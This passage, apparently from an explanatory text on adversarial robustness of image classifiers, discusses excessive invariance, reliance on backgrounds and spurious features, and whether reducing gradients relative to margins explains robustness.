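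The problem can also appear at smaller budgets. Suppose a faint stroke that changes each pixel it covers by 0.3 turns a three into an eight. A classifier that robustly labels the original "three" at that budget will also label the eight "three", which is wrong. This is called excessive invariance. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Florian Tramèr and colleagues made such images for robust digit classifiers. People saw a different digit after the change, but the classifiers kept the old label, in some cases with a mathematical proof that no change of that size could alter it. Defences against ordinary adversarial examples made such errors more common.

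Ordinary training can also make a network excessively invariant, as Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues had already found in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). They used networks whose computation can run backwards, so they could change the visible content of a picture while keeping its logits the same. They partly blame the usual training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence for the label but does not require it to use all the evidence. A network can therefore be too sensitive to some changes in a picture and fail to respond to others.

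### Leaning on the background

A robust feature can come from the background instead of the object. Suppose a cow's shape gives a signal of size 0.1 that is right 98 per cent of the time, while the grass behind it gives a signal of size 1 that is right 90 per cent of the time. An attacker who can change each signal by up to 0.2 can reverse the first but only weaken the second to 0.8. A classifier that uses the grass is therefore right 90 per cent of the time with or without the attack, and adversarial training will favour it. In photographs where the background carries no information, this classifier does no better than chance, while one that uses the shape is still right 98 per cent of the time. The strong feature in Tsipras and colleagues' model could equally be a background.

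In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022), Mazda Moayeri and colleagues proved that adversarial training of a linear model with an L1 or L2 budget increases its reliance on spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but have no stable connection with it. With an L-infinity budget, this happens only if the spurious features vary on a larger scale than the genuine ones, as in the example of the cow. The researchers also tested 20 adversarially trained networks on five sets of photographs and found that these networks relied on backgrounds more than ordinary networks did.

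This also limits what we can learn about a model from a clear saliency map. A sparse, readable map may trace the cow's outline even if the model relies on the grass, and we can only measure that reliance by changing the grass.

### What the interventions prove about cause

A smaller gradient makes a network harder to fool only if the margin does not shrink with it. The earlier linear classifier, with 3,072 weights of size 0.01, had a gradient with an L1 norm of 30.7. With a margin of 0.9, an attacker needs to change each value by about 0.029. Halving all the logits halves both the gradient and the margin, so the attacker still needs a change of about 0.029. Galloway and colleagues make the same point about deep networks. A defense therefore has to reduce the gradient relative to the margin. Gradient penalties can do this because they are added to the ordinary loss, which is lower when margins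 are larger.

For very small changes, this ratio determines vulnerability almost by definition, so lowering it predictably helps. The ImageNet comparison shows that the gradient at unaltered pictures still matters a great deal at 4/255, since controlling it there gave most of the robustness of adversarial training. It also shows that high-dimensional inputs don't make the extreme fragility of ordinary networks inevitable, because a network with the same architecture and number of pixels can avoid much of it.

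These experiments do not show where the original sensitivity came from. Both methods must change the function the network computes to lower the ratio, and the evidence suggests that the learned features change too. Accuracy on unaltered pictures falls, successful attacks look more like real objects, gradients move to the edges, and reliance on backgrounds grows. The gain in robustness could come from removing leftover weights, reducing interference between features, or giving up fragile but predictive patterns.

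The lost accuracy is some evidence for the last of these. Removing weights that the network never relied on should not reduce accuracy, as with x₁ + 100x₂, whereas removing a useful pattern should, as with x₁ + 40x₂. But robust training is also a harder task, and a network may lose accuracy because it has too few units or too little data to do it well, or because the budget forces it to ignore real differences between classes.

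A more specific intervention would change one source of sensitivity and leave the others alone. Melamed and colleagues did this for leftover weights by shrinking the initial weights of their digit networks. The same experiment is much harder with photographs because they have no cleanly unused directions.
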